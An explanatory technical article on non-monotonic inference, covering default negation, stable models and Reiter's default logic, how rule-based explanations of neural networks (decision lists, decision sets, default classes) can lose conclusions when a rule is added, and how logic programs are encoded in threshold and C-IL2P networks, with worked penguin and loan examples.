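# Non-monotonic rules in neural networks: why adding a rule can invalidate an earlier conclusion

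## What does it mean for a new rule to cancel an earlier conclusion?

A set of rules is non-monotonic when adding a rule or fact can invalidate a conclusion that the original set supported. This happens often in everyday reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001, revised 2024) gives the example of someone who sees wet streets and infers that it has rained, then drops the inference after recalling that the city cleans the streets today and that the rooftops are dry. A mathematical theorem, by contrast, stays proved no matter how many axioms a mathematician adds. Non-monotonic logic, which took shape in the late 1970s, studies inferences that a reasoner may later have to withdraw.

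Since the 1990s, researchers have built neural networks that compute with non-monotonic rules and have searched for rules with exceptions inside networks that learned from examples. The search matters for explaining a network's decisions, because an explanation made of such rules may stop holding once somebody finds another rule.

### Rules, facts and consequences

A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this conclusion holds". Logicians call the conclusion the head and the conditions the body. A fact is a rule with an empty body, so its conclusion holds unconditionally. Atoms are the simple statements that make up heads and bodies, such as `bird` or `penguin`.

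If no rule contains a negation, we can find the consequences of a set of rules by chaining. We start with a collection of the facts, add the head of any rule whose conditions are all in the collection, and repeat until there is nothing new to add. With the fact `penguin` and the rule `bird if penguin`, we start with `penguin`, add `bird`, and stop. Adding more rules or facts never removes anything from the collection, because every rule that fired before still has all its conditions met.

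Inference is monotonic if adding information never invalidates a conclusion (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007, *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*). More precisely, whenever a set of rules and facts A is contained in another set B, every consequence of A is also a consequence of B. Classical logic has this property. Inference is non-monotonic if there is even one case where A supports a conclusion that B does not.

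### The bird and the penguin

The standard counterexample concerns a bird. It needs one rule and one fact:

```
flies if bird and ~ab
bird
```

The sign `~` stands for default negation, and `~ab` means "not shown to be abnormal". The atom `ab` collects whatever might make this bird an exception. No rule here has `ab` as its head, so nothing can establish it, and by convention what nobody can establish counts as false. Both conditions of the rule therefore hold, and `flies` follows. Now add two lines:

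```
ab if penguin
penguin
```

The fact `penguin` and the rule `ab if penguin` together give `ab`, so the condition `~ab` fails and `flies` no longer follows, even though the original two lines are unchanged. Both additions are needed. With only `ab if penguin`, the program lacks the fact `penguin`, and with only `penguin`, it lacks a rule that derives `ab`, so `flies` still follows in either case.

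The Stanford entry has a version of the rule without `ab`, in which the body is "bird, not penguin". It gives the same answers, but a person who then learns about ostriches has to edit the rule. With the `ab` version, they can add `ab if ostrich` instead. The abnormality device goes back to John McCarthy, whose 1980 system of circumscription keeps the class of abnormal things as small as the available information allows.

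With default negation, chaining alone no longer determines what follows from the rules. Whether `~ab` holds depends on whether `ab` is derived later, so a reasoner could apply the flying rule first and only then discover that the bird is a penguin. In 1988, Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz dealt with this problem for logic programs, which are sets of rules whose conditions may include default negation. They used the following test, which Lierler (2024) restates in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*.

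1. Guess a set X of atoms as the complete list of what holds.
2. Strike out every rule with a condition `~c` where c is in X.
3. Delete the remaining `~` conditions, which X makes true.
4. Chain through the rules that are left. If the result is exactly X, the guess was right, and X is a stable model, also called an answer set.

For the two-line program, we can guess X = {bird, flies}. Since `ab` is not in X, the rule simplifies to `flies if bird`, and chaining gives {bird, flies}, which matches the guess. For the four-line program, we can guess X = {bird, penguin, ab}. Since `ab` is now in X, we remove the flying rule, and chaining through the remaining rules gives {bird, penguin, ab}, which also matches. The guess {bird, penguin, flies} fails because chaining also produces `ab`, which is not in the guess.

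Gelfond and Lifschitz called a program well-behaved when it has exactly one stable model, and its consequences are then the atoms in that model. The pair `a if ~b` and `b if ~a` is not well-behaved because it has two stable models, {a} and {b}. The lone rule `p if ~p` has none, because the rule derives p when p is left out but is deleted when p is included, leaving nothing to derive it. When a program has two stable models, somebody must decide whether a consequence has to hold in both or only in one.

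### Two ways of saying no

The closed-world assumption treats any statement that cannot be shown to be true as false. Raymond Reiter's 1978 survey *On Reasoning by Default* illustrates it with an airline timetable. A traveller looks for a direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, finds none in the schedule, and concludes that there is none. Listing the routes the airline doesn't fly would be impractical, because they vastly outnumber the ones it does. The assumption breaks down when the timetable is incomplete. If the compilers left out a Vancouver to Chicago flight because they did not know whether Air Canada offered one, the traveller would still conclude that it did not.

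Default negation, written `~p`, means that p has not been shown true, while classical negation, written `¬p`, means that p has been shown false. Early logic programs had only `~`. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added `¬` because programs without it could not deal directly with incomplete information. When asked about p, a well-behaved program with both signs answers "yes" if p is in its answer set, "no" if `¬p` is, and "unknown" if neither is.

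One of their examples is the single rule `¬q if ~p`, which makes q false if there is no evidence that p is true. No rule supports p, so the answer set is {¬q}. The program returns "no" for q but "unknown" for p, even though it used the lack of evidence for p to conclude ¬q. A programmer who wants p to be false when there is no evidence for it can add the rule `¬p if ~p` and leave other atoms open.

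The same distinction applies to the penguin. Losing the conclusion `flies` is weaker than gaining `¬flies`. If the author wants classical negation and adds no closed-world rule for flying, the four-line program doesn't determine whether the penguin flies. Concluding that it doesn't fly requires another rule, `¬flies if penguin`.

These rules can also be applied in only one direction. Given the fact `¬p`, the rule `q if ¬p` yields q, but the rule `p if ¬q` yields nothing, although classical logic treats the corresponding conditionals as equivalent. Lierler quotes Gelfond and Lifschitz's explanation that they intend such expressions as inference rules.

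### Why ordinary logic was not enough

Reiter's survey shows what motivated non-monotonic reasoning. Suppose an engineer writes in first-order logic that all birds fly, that penguins are birds, and that penguins do not fly. These statements contradict one another if any penguin exists. The engineer can remove the contradiction by listing the exceptions, so that every bird that is not a penguin, not an ostrich and so on flies. But then the system can't conclude that Tweety flies when told only that Tweety is a bird. It must first prove that Tweety is not a penguin and not an ostrich, and it has no information from which to prove either.

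Reiter's solution was an operator that means "fail to deduce". A bird is assumed to fly if the attempt to deduce that it is a penguin, an ostrich or another exception fails. He recognised that this gives up monotonicity, which he called the extension property, following Patrick Hayes, and which he said all "respectable" logics satisfy. He also saw that in full first-order logic no general procedure can confirm that a statement is not deducible, so a reasoner may be unable to tell whether a default applies. (For a finite program of atoms, like the bird program, a computer can settle the matter by checking every possible X.) Another practical problem is that withdrawing one conclusion can mean withdrawing others that depend on it. His example is a travel consultant who assumes that a client starts from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and then hears that the client starts from Los Angeles.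 The consultant must then drop the first leg of the plan, and perhaps the last. Reiter suggested storing each derived fact with the default assumptions behind it, so that the consultant can find what to undo.

The full system came soon after. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic of defaults whose conclusions are best seen as beliefs that later observations may overturn. It appeared in 1980 in a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Stanford entry describes as the field's coming of age. A default in Reiter's logic has three parts:

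(γ : θ) / τ

In Reiter's default logic, a rule allows the conclusion τ if γ is known and there is no evidence that θ is false. For the bird, γ is "it is a bird", θ is "it is not abnormal" and τ is "it flies". As with stable models, one has to guess a whole set of conclusions and then check that the rules produce the same set. Reiter called a set that passes this check an extension. Gelfond and Lifschitz showed that their programs with both negations are identical to a special case of Reiter's default theories, which explains the resemblance.

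Not everyone accepts that these systems are non-monotonic. Ivan Kramosil claimed in 1975 to have proved that default rules either make a theory meaningless or add nothing to it, and Reiter answered that the proof rested on a wrong definition of a theorem. *Exploring the definition of non-monotonicity* (2024) argues that many such logics are actually monotonic, because they remove accepted premises between steps or swap one set of inference rules for another, and the definition permits neither. This conflicts with Frankish's description in *Non-monotonic inference* (2005), in which a conclusion is withdrawn although no original premise is retracted.

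The bird program fits Frankish's description, because its first two lines and the four-step test stay the same after the addition. The objection has some merit, since one could count "this bird is normal" as a tacit premise that the larger program no longer has. If every tacit premise were listed, the inference would be monotonic. But a person who relied on `flies` never listed that premise, and still loses the conclusion. So the disagreement seems to be mostly about which premises to list, and settling it would not solve the practical problem.

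### What a unit in a network does

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each value it receives from other units by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. In the simplest design, the unit's output, called its activation, is 1 if the sum exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. Positive weights push the unit towards activity, while negative weights, called inhibitory, hold it back. Most networks today use graded activations instead of only 0 and 1, so anyone who reads them as "true" or "false" must choose a cut-off.

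Two units are enough to implement the bird example. Both have a threshold of 0.5. The unit `ab` has a weight of +1 from the input `penguin`, and the unit `flies` has a weight of +1 from `bird` and −1 from `ab`. When `bird` is 1 and `penguin` is 0, `ab` receives 0 and stays off, so `flies` receives 1, which exceeds its threshold, and turns on. When `penguin` is also 1, `ab` turns on, so `flies` receives 1 − 1 = 0 and turns off. The inhibitory weight serves the same function as the sign `~`, although larger programs need a more careful choice of weights and thresholds.

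### Why the network itself retracts nothing

It is tempting to stop there and say that the network reasons non-monotonically. Two confusions are in the way.

The word "monotonic" can cause confusion because mathematicians also apply it to functions. They call a function monotone if its output never falls when an input rises. A network of threshold units without negative weights computes a monotone function. The bird network does not, because raising `penguin` from 0 to 1 while `bird` is 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Inference is monotonic if adding information never removes a conclusion, and this can hold even when the function involved is not monotone. For example, the classical statement "it flies exactly when it is a bird and not a penguin" describes the same function as the network, but classical reasoning from it is monotonic. Given only "it is a bird", nothing follows about flight.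 Given also "it is a penguin", it follows that the animal does not fly, and no earlier conclusion is lost because there was none.

Once training ends and the weights are fixed, a neural network computes a fixed function, with one output for each complete setting of its inputs. The example network outputs 1 for a bird that is not a penguin and 0 for a bird that is. The second output does not retract the first, because the two outputs concern different animals. Once every input is specified, there is no more information about the inputs to add.

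Non-monotonicity appears when somebody reads an inactive input as "not known". Suppose a user knows that the animal is a bird and knows nothing else. The network still needs a number for `penguin`, the user leaves it at 0, the output comes on, and the user concludes that the animal flies. Later the user learns that it is a penguin, sets the input to 1, and has to withdraw the conclusion. A more cautious user could refuse to conclude anything that some value of the missing input would overturn. The two policies give different answers from the same weights:

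| What the user knows | Missing inputs set to 0 | Missing inputs left open |
|---|---|---|
| bird | flies | no conclusion |
| bird, penguin | does not fly | does not fly |
| bird, not a penguin | flies | flies |

Under the cautious policy, no later fact about the same animal can remove a conclusion, whatever function the network computes, because the user has already considered every way of filling the gaps. The first row shows the drawback of this policy.

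If unknown inputs are set to 0, adding a fact means raising an input from 0 to 1. A user can then lose the conclusion that the output is on exactly when the network's function is not monotone, so the two senses of "monotonic" agree for such conclusions. A user can lose the conclusion that the output is off even when the function is monotone. For example, an alarm unit with positive weights from `smoke` and `heat` computes a monotone function, but a user who knows of neither and concludes that the alarm is silent must withdraw that conclusion on learning of smoke.

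Whether missing information can reasonably be entered as 0 depends on how people prepared the inputs. In an example from the textbook chapter *Propositions and Inference*, a description of an electrical system omits a switch because it is down, and a reader who knows this convention interprets the omission correctly. The assumption is less safe in a medical record, where a 0 under "allergy" may mean that a test came back negative or that nobody ran one. A designer can distinguish these cases by using two inputs per feature, one for "shown true" and one for "shown false". This corresponds to a logic programming technique in which a preprocessor removes classical negation by treating `¬p` as a separate atom.

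Reiter had noticed something similar outside neural networks, in the taxonomies of his day, which were diagrams that placed dogs under mammals. A program that searched such a diagram concluded that Fido the dog was not a reptile because it found no path from "dog" up to "reptile". The diagram contained nothing to show that mammals and reptiles are distinct. That knowledge was in the procedure for reading the diagram. Similarly, the `~` in the bird network depends on what the user decides a 0 means.

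All these additions were facts, but a rule can also be added, in two ways. An engineer can change a weight or add a unit, which changes the function the network computes. Or someone extracting rules from the network can find another one while the weights stay the same. Someone who has written down `flies if bird` and then discovers what the `penguin` input does must revise the list, even though the network hasn't changed. How much of the list has to change depends on its form, such as whether its rules apply in a fixed order or whether it falls back on a default class when no rule fits.

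## Which kinds of rule explanation can lose conclusions when a rule is added?

Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 articles on ways to make a model's decisions understandable. They write that most rule-based explanation methods are monotonic, meaning that the set of derivable statements grows as the method adds rules. They add that a new rule sometimes invalidates a conclusion that other rules supported. Their example is a 2001 method by Artur d'Avila Garcez, Krysia Broda and Dov Gabbay that extracts rules containing default negation.

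They give no count for the claim, and their definition combines two properties that can occur separately. A method may only add rules to its list while the set of conclusions a reader can draw from the list shrinks. Whether that happens depends on what the reader does when no rule applies to a case or when two rules give different answers. Common formats have conventions for these situations, and some of these conventions allow a new rule to invalidate an earlier conclusion.

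### One new rule in five formats

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and an analyst extracts rules from it. Three people apply. Ana has a steady income and low debt, but she recently failed to repay a loan. Ben has high debt and no steady income, but he has always repaid. Cleo has a steady income, low debt and a clean record. The analyst then finds one more rule, `refuse if defaulted`, where `defaulted` means the applicant recently failed to repay a loan. (This sense of "default" is unrelated to default rules or default negation.) The applicants' files and the network's weights stay the same, so any change in the conclusions comes from the added rule. The table shows what follows for Ana.

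| Format | Rules before the addition | Ana before | Ana after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for one class only | `refuse if high_debt` | no conclusion | refuse |
| Rules plus a default class | `refuse if high_debt`; otherwise approve | approve | refuse |
| Ordered "else if" list | if `high_debt`, refuse; else if `steady_income`, approve; else refuse | approve | refuse if the new rule stands above the approval line, approve if it stands below |
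| Unordered set for several classes | `refuse if high_debt`; `approve if steady_income` | approve | both approve and refuse, until someone chooses a tie-break |
| Rule with a written exception | `refuse if high_debt`; `approve if steady_income and ~refuse` | approve | refuse |

Ben's refusal survives in every format, and so does Cleo's approval wherever the rules gave her one.

If all the rules are for refusal, adding one can add conclusions but never remove any. This format fits the review's description best, but it is easy to add a default class without noticing. *Bayesian rule sets for interpretable classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2016) uses one-class rules as a classifier, which labels a case positive if it satisfies at least one rule and negative otherwise. Each new rule can therefore change some labels from negative to positive. Likewise, a loan officer who approves every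 application that no refusal rule covers has added a default class without changing the rules. This is the same closed-world assumption as in the airline timetable example.

A default class is the answer for every case that no rule covers. If all the rules support one class and the default is the other, adding another such rule can only move cases out of the default class. A new refusal rule can therefore undo anybody's approval, including Cleo's, but it can't undo Ben's refusal.

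In an ordered list, or decision list, the first rule whose conditions hold decides the case, so a new rule's effect depends on its position as well as its content. A new refusal rule placed above the approval rule refuses Ana before her income is considered. Placed just before the final "else", it changes nothing, because the "else" already refuses everyone who gets that far. A new rule affects only the cases that meet its conditions and don't meet those of any rule above it. Rules added at the end of the list can therefore withdraw only conclusions that came from the final "else", and if there is no final "else", they withdraw nothing.

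The unordered set gives Ana both an approval and a refusal, so adding the new rule hasn't removed any conclusion. But the network gives only one answer per applicant, so the two conclusions contradict each other and the bank can't act on them. If the bank gives priority to refusals, Ana loses her approval. If it gives priority to older rules, she keeps it and the new rule has no effect in her case.

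With the written exception, the new rule gives `refuse`, so the condition `~refuse` fails and the approval no longer follows. If the analyst had instead written `approve if steady_income and ~high_debt`, the new rule would not have affected the approval, and Ana would again have had both answers. In a logic program, a new rule can cancel a conclusion only if the rule's head, or something that depends on it through other rules, appears behind a `~`.

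### Same rules, different readings

Whether a new rule can remove an earlier conclusion depends on how the rules are combined, not on their "if-then" wording. The approval line has the same condition and conclusion in the ordered list and the unordered set, but the new rule can remove Ana's approval in the list, while in the set it only contradicts that approval.

The analyst can even turn the list into a set that gives the same answers, by writing out every condition:

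```
refuse  if high_debt
approve if steady_income and ¬high_debt
refuse  if ¬steady_income and ¬high_debt
```

These lines work in any order, and exactly one of them applies to each applicant. But if the analyst adds `refuse if defaulted`, Ana is both approved and refused. To get only a refusal, the analyst has to edit the approval line to also require `¬defaulted`. The list and its rewritten version compute the same function, but adding a rule affects them differently.

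*A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) has a small example of this work. Its rules predict whether someone goes on a date. The answer is no if the television programme is good, no if it is a weekday, and yes if the programme is bad and it is the weekend. The "yes" rule avoids conflict because it requires the opposite of each reason for "no". If it required warm weather instead of a bad programme, a warm weekend with good television would get both answers. Each new reason for "no" would also require another edit to the "yes" rule. The abnormality predicate `ab` in the bird program avoids this editing but makes `flies` revocable.

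Whether rules are non-monotonic can also depend on how the user reads them. In an example from *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022), a user first receives the rule "class 1 if f > 0" and later the rule "class 0 if f > 10 and g > 3". Both apply to an input with f = 20 and g = 5. If the user treats them as a plain set, they contradict each other. If the user gives priority to the rule with the narrower conditions, class 0 replaces class 1, so the rules are non-monotonic.

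### The default class in the review's own example

Vilone and Longo illustrate rule extraction with output from DIMLP (Discretized Interpretable Multi-Layer Perceptron), a type of network designed so that an algorithm can turn class boundaries into threshold conditions on the inputs. Their example has one rule for class 1, one rule for class 2, and class 3 as the default. They remark shortly afterwards that most methods are monotonic, but class 3 has no rule of its own, so a new rule for either of the other classes could withdraw its conclusions.

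*Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks* (Bologna and Hayashi, 2017) contains an almost identical rule set, extracted from networks trained on thyroid records, with the classes numbered differently. One rule identifies an underactive thyroid, the other identifies an overactive one, and patients who match neither are classified as normal by default. Both rules require the input x17 to exceed 0.0061, so a patient with an x17 of 0.005 is classified as normal. If someone later extracted a rule for underactive thyroids that covered some patients with values this low, those patients would no longer be classified as normal, even though the two original rules had not changed.

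This could matter for a large share of patients, since 92.6% of the 7,200 records are normal and the default line gives no reason for any of them. But a new rule that describes the networks correctly can overturn a conclusion only where the old rules got the networks wrong. The small rule set agreed with the networks on all but about 19 of the 3,428 test patients (99.44% fidelity), so revisions should be rare for patients like these. The test is weaker evidence about patients who differ from them.

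The default line was also an editorial choice. Bologna and Hayashi used it to replace the rules for the normal class so that they could compare their results with other published ones. Without a default line, the network itself classifies any case that no rule covers, so adding a rule that agrees with the network doesn't change the answer. Bologna and Hayashi acknowledge that dropping the rules for healthy patients makes the set smaller but means it can't be used to explain why a patient is healthy.

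The claim that "most methods are monotonic" looks doubtful when applied to conclusions, although nobody seems to have counted. The question is still relevant. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbolic explanations or constraints, and found that rule sets and decision trees remain the dominant form of explanation. They include ordered lists among the extracted rules. The 2001 method differs from default classes and ordered lists because it writes the possible exceptions into the rules, where a reader can see them without having to know a convention.

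### Decision sets and their tie-breaks

Some researchers prefer unordered rules because a person can read them one at a time. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, proposed learning such rules directly from data. Their definition of a decision set has three parts:

- If a case satisfies exactly one rule, it gets that rule's class.
- If it satisfies no rule, it gets a default label.
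- If it satisfies more than one rule, a tie-breaking function chooses the class.

The user picks the default label and the tie-breaking function. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the most common class in the training data as the default in their experiments. They broke ties in favour of the rule with the highest F1 score, which combines how often a rule is right when it applies with how many cases of its class it finds. They also suggest alternatives, such as a majority vote among the rules that apply, but that would not settle Ana's case because the two rules that apply to her give different labels.

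The F1 tie-break gives the decision set an implicit order. If we sort the rules by F1 score from highest to lowest, join them with "else if" and put the default label at the end, the resulting decision list always gives the same answer as the decision set, unless two rules have equal scores. A new rule is placed by its score, so it can overturn any conclusion that rests on lower-scoring rules or on the default label. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) argues more generally that most methods described as learning unordered rules handle overlaps in a way that introduces an implicit order.

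Lakkaraju and colleagues report that their experiments needed the default label or the tie-break for 14% to 22% of cases, which they regard as infrequent. This figure covers only the existing rules. It does not measure how many conclusions a new rule could remove, because a case that now satisfies one rule may also satisfy the new one.

Their learning procedure penalises overlap, so conflicts should be less common than in a set built without regard to it. But the procedure measures overlap only on the records in the dataset, so the rules may still conflict on a new case, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet*. They knew of no method that could guarantee a decision set with exactly one answer for every possible input without using a default or a tie-break.

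Rules in a decision set can easily overlap. In the published example, one rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over whose BMI value is at least 0.2. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a BMI value of 0.3 satisfies both, and the printed rules alone do not determine which diagnosis to predict.

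(The same paper proves that its learning objective is "non-monotone", but that concerns a function, not inference: a rule set's score may fall when a rule joins it.)

Decision sets later became a format for explaining other models. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) uses a two-level version, in which an outer condition picks out a group of cases and the inner rules describe how the model labels that group. This version also needs a default function and a tie-breaking function. Readers need to know both functions as well as the rules to work out what the explanation predicts.

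### What a single line of a list leaves out

People often quote one rule from an explanation, usually the one that decided their case. With a decision list this can mislead them, because each rule applies only when none of the rules above it do. Bologna and Hayashi call these unwritten conditions hidden antecedents. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) calls the decision process of such lists "completely transparent to the user", which seems fair for someone who works through the list from the top with a single case.

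Lakkaraju and colleagues give an example from a list that predicts diseases. Its third line predicts diabetes for patients aged 60 or over with a BMI value of at least 0.2. The two lines above it deal with lung cancer and depression. The third line therefore applies only to patients who meet the age and BMI conditions, have no recorded risk of depression, and are not smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness.

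They also tested whether readers notice this by giving 47 students from a Stanford data mining course either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the same medical records. The students described in writing the patients with a given disease. Their descriptions were correct 81% of the time with the decision set and 17% of the time with the list. One of the most common mistakes with the list was forgetting the conditions that earlier lines imply. The gap was smaller on true-or-false questions, where 97% of answers were correct with the set and 82% with the list.

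These students already knew about if–then–else statements, so other readers might do worse. However, the decision set and the list came from different learning algorithms and contained different rules, so the "else" may not explain the whole gap. The graders checked whether a description covered all the rules for a disease, so it is unclear whether readers of the decision set would have remembered the tie-break.

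Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that quoting a line can go wrong in both directions at once. Their list has six yes-or-no inputs and begins like this:

```
if x1 and x3              then 1
else if x2 and x4 and x6  then 0
else if ¬x1 and x3        then 1
else if x4 and x6         then 0
```

When x2, x4 and x6 are true and the rest are false, the second line applies and the answer is 0. The obvious explanation, "because x2, x4 and x6 are true", doesn't guarantee that answer. If x1 and x3 become true as well, the first line applies instead and the answer changes to 1. The shortest explanation that guarantees the answer is that x3 is false and x4 and x6 are true. With x3 false, neither line that leads to 1 can apply, and with x4 and x6 true, one of the lines that lead to 0 must apply. The obvious explanation therefore omits the necessary condition on x3 and includes x2, which this explanation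 doesn't need.

Decision trees avoid the omission. A tree applies a series of tests that ends at a leaf, which holds the answer, and the path to a leaf contains every condition on which that answer depends. A reader can read the path as a rule, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev confirm that the rule will be correct, though it may contain many conditions that make no difference. But an analyst can't just append a rule to a tree. To account for Ana's unpaid loan, they would have to split the leaf where she was approved, replacing its rule with two narrower ones.

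## How can a neural network store a rule that has exceptions?

You can add a rule to a logic program by writing another line, without having to split a leaf as you would in a decision tree. In 1994 the computer scientists Hölldobler and Kalinke found a way to build neural networks that can be extended similarly, by giving each rule its own unit and adding a unit for each new rule. Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda later revised and extended the construction in *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) still describes it as a common method for putting symbolic knowledge into a network.

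### The immediate consequence operator

The network carries out an operation on the rules, called the immediate consequence operator and written T_P, where P is the program. The operator takes a set of atoms I, treats those atoms as true and all others as false, and returns the head of every rule whose conditions then hold:

```
T_P(I) = { A : some rule in P has head A, and all its conditions hold in I }
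```

Take the four-line bird program, with the rules `flies if bird and ~ab` and `ab if penguin` and the facts `bird` and `penguin`. Starting from the empty set and applying T_P four times gives:

```
{ }
{bird, penguin}
{bird, penguin, ab, flies}
{bird, penguin, ab}
{bird, penguin, ab}
```

The operator derives the facts in every application. In the second, it derives both `flies` and `ab`, because `ab` was not yet in the set when it checked `~ab`. In the third, `ab` is in the set, so the flying rule fails and the operator no longer derives `flies`. Further applications don't change the set, which is the program's stable model.

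Unlike simple chaining, T_P can drop an atom, because it keeps an atom only if some rule derives it again from the current set. This makes no difference for a program without `~` when starting from the empty set. In a program with `~`, a larger input set can produce a smaller output set.

A set that T_P returns unchanged is a fixed point. Logicians also call it a supported model, because a rule supports every atom in it. Every stable model is a supported model, but the reverse isn't true. The rule `p if p` has two supported models, the empty set and {p}, but only the empty set is stable, because chaining from nothing never produces p. A network that computes T_P for this rule will therefore keep p on if it starts with p on, even though p's only support is itself.

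### One hidden unit per rule

Hölldobler and Kalinke's network has three layers of threshold units. The input layer and the output layer each have one unit per atom. The layer between them, called the hidden layer, has one unit per rule. To build the network from a program, an engineer does the following:

1. For each rule, connect the input units of its conditions to the rule's hidden unit, with weight +1 for an ordinary condition and −1 for a condition with `~`.
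2. Set the hidden unit's threshold to l − 0.5, where l is the number of conditions without `~`.
3. Connect the hidden unit to the output unit of the rule's head with weight 1, and give every output unit a threshold of 0.5.
4. Connect each output unit back to the input unit for the same atom, with weight 1.

The threshold l − 0.5 ensures that the hidden unit turns on only when every condition holds. When they all hold, the ordinary conditions contribute l and the `~` conditions contribute 0, so the sum is l, which is 0.5 above the threshold. If an ordinary condition is missing or an excluded atom is present, the sum is at most l − 1, which is 0.5 below the threshold. A fact has no conditions, so its hidden unit has a threshold of −0.5 and is always on. An output unit turns on when the hidden unit for at least one of its rules is on.

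One pass from input to output therefore computes T_P exactly, and the connections in step 4 feed the result back as input for the next pass. The network has about as many units as the program has atoms and rules, and each pass takes two steps regardless of the program's length.

The bird network at the start of this discussion needed no hidden layer because `flies` had only one rule. Suppose one threshold unit has to handle two rules, `flies if bird and healthy` and `flies if plane and fuelled`. The weights for `bird` and `healthy` must together reach the threshold, and so must those for `plane` and `fuelled`, so all four weights add up to at least twice the threshold. But `bird` with `fuelled` must stay below the threshold, and so must `plane` with `healthy`, so the same four weights must also add up to less than twice the threshold, which is impossible. Hitzler and colleagues prove the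 same limitation with a slightly larger program that contains no negation, whereas the textbook argument for hidden layers uses exclusive-or (one or the other but not both), which needs negation.

### From threshold units to trainable ones

Networks of this kind can run a program but can't learn from examples by backpropagation, the usual method. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the output error, then adjusts each weight to reduce it. A threshold unit's output is constant except where it jumps, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect.

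*The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999, *Applied Intelligence*) describes C-IL2P, a system that solves this by using units whose output rises smoothly. It keeps Hölldobler and Kalinke's layout of one hidden unit per rule, but its weights are W and −W instead of 1 and −1.

*Applying the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming System to Power System*, an earlier paper on the system by d'Avila Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva, sets the hidden threshold at (p − ½)W for a rule with p ordinary conditions, and the output threshold at W/2. Its theorem states that some positive W makes the network compute T_P, but not every positive W works. Suppose that two rules share a head, that each has one unmet condition, and that the units follow the standard logistic curve from 0 to 1. With W = 1, each hidden unit should be off but still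 has an activation of 0.38. Together they send 0.76 to the output unit, whose threshold is 0.5, so the head comes on although neither rule applies. This can't happen with threshold units, because they output exactly 0 when they are off.

A safe encoding has to state how far on counts as on. The usual C-IL2P encoding has activations between −1 and 1, following the curve

```
h(x) = 2 / (1 + e^(−βx)) − 1
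```

where x is the unit's weighted input minus its threshold, and β sets how steep the curve is. The designer picks a bound Amin between 0 and 1. An atom counts as true if its activation is at least Amin and false if it is at most −Amin, and values in between have no meaning. Let M be the largest number of conditions in any rule, or the largest number of rules with the same head, whichever is greater. Then the conditions are:

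```
Amin > (M − 1) / (M + 1)

W ≥ (2/β) · ln((1 + Amin) / (1 − Amin)) / ((M + 1)·Amin − (M − 1))

hidden threshold for a rule with k conditions:   (k − 1)(1 + Amin)·W / 2
output threshold for a head with r rules:        (1 − r)(1 + Amin)·W / 2
```

All four follow from comparing two worst cases. Suppose a rule has k conditions and all of them barely hold. Each contributes Amin·W, for a total of k·Amin·W. If instead one condition barely fails while the others hold as strongly as possible, the total is (k − 1)W − Amin·W. The hidden unit must turn on in the first case and stay off in the second, so the first total must be larger, which the condition on Amin ensures. With a lower Amin, several strong conditions could make up for a failed one.

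The hidden threshold is the midpoint between the two totals, which leaves the same margin on both sides. The condition on W makes that margin wide enough for the unit's activation to reach Amin or −Amin. Without this condition, the activation would have the right sign but might fall between −Amin and Amin, where it has no meaning, and the error could grow from pass to pass. The same argument, applied to rules instead of conditions, gives the output threshold. The output unit must turn on even when one rule barely fires and the other r − 1 are fully off, so its threshold falls as r grows.

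### The penguin, pass by pass

In the bird program, the flying rule has two conditions, the other rule has one, and no two rules share a head, so M is 2 and Amin must exceed 1/3. With Amin = 0.5 and β = 1, W must be at least 2·ln 3 / 0.5, or about 4.39. If W is 4.5, the hidden unit for `flies if bird and ~ab` receives `bird` with weight 4.5 and `ab` with weight −4.5, and its threshold is 1.5 × 4.5 / 2 = 3.375. The hidden unit for `ab if penguin` and both output units have a threshold of 0.

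With `bird` and `penguin` held at 1, and `ab` and `flies` starting at −1, the flying rule's hidden unit receives 4.5 from `bird` in the first pass and another 4.5 from `ab`, since −4.5 times −1 is positive. Subtracting the threshold of 3.375 leaves 5.625, so the unit turns on, with an activation of 0.993, and turns on `flies`. In the same pass, `penguin` turns on `ab`. In the second pass `ab` is 0.976, so it contributes −4.39. The hidden unit's net input is then 4.5 − 4.39 − 3.375 = −3.27, so it turns off, and so does `flies`.

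| | `ab` | `flies` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | −1 |
| After pass 1 | 0.976 | 0.977 |
| After pass 2 | 0.976 | −0.970 |
| After pass 3 | 0.976 | −0.970 |

`flies` turns on in the first pass and off in the second because the signal from `penguin` takes one pass to reach `ab` and another to reach `flies`. Reading the output before the second pass therefore gives a wrong answer. The change between passes is not non-monotonic inference, since no information arrived between them and `flies` was never a consequence of the program.

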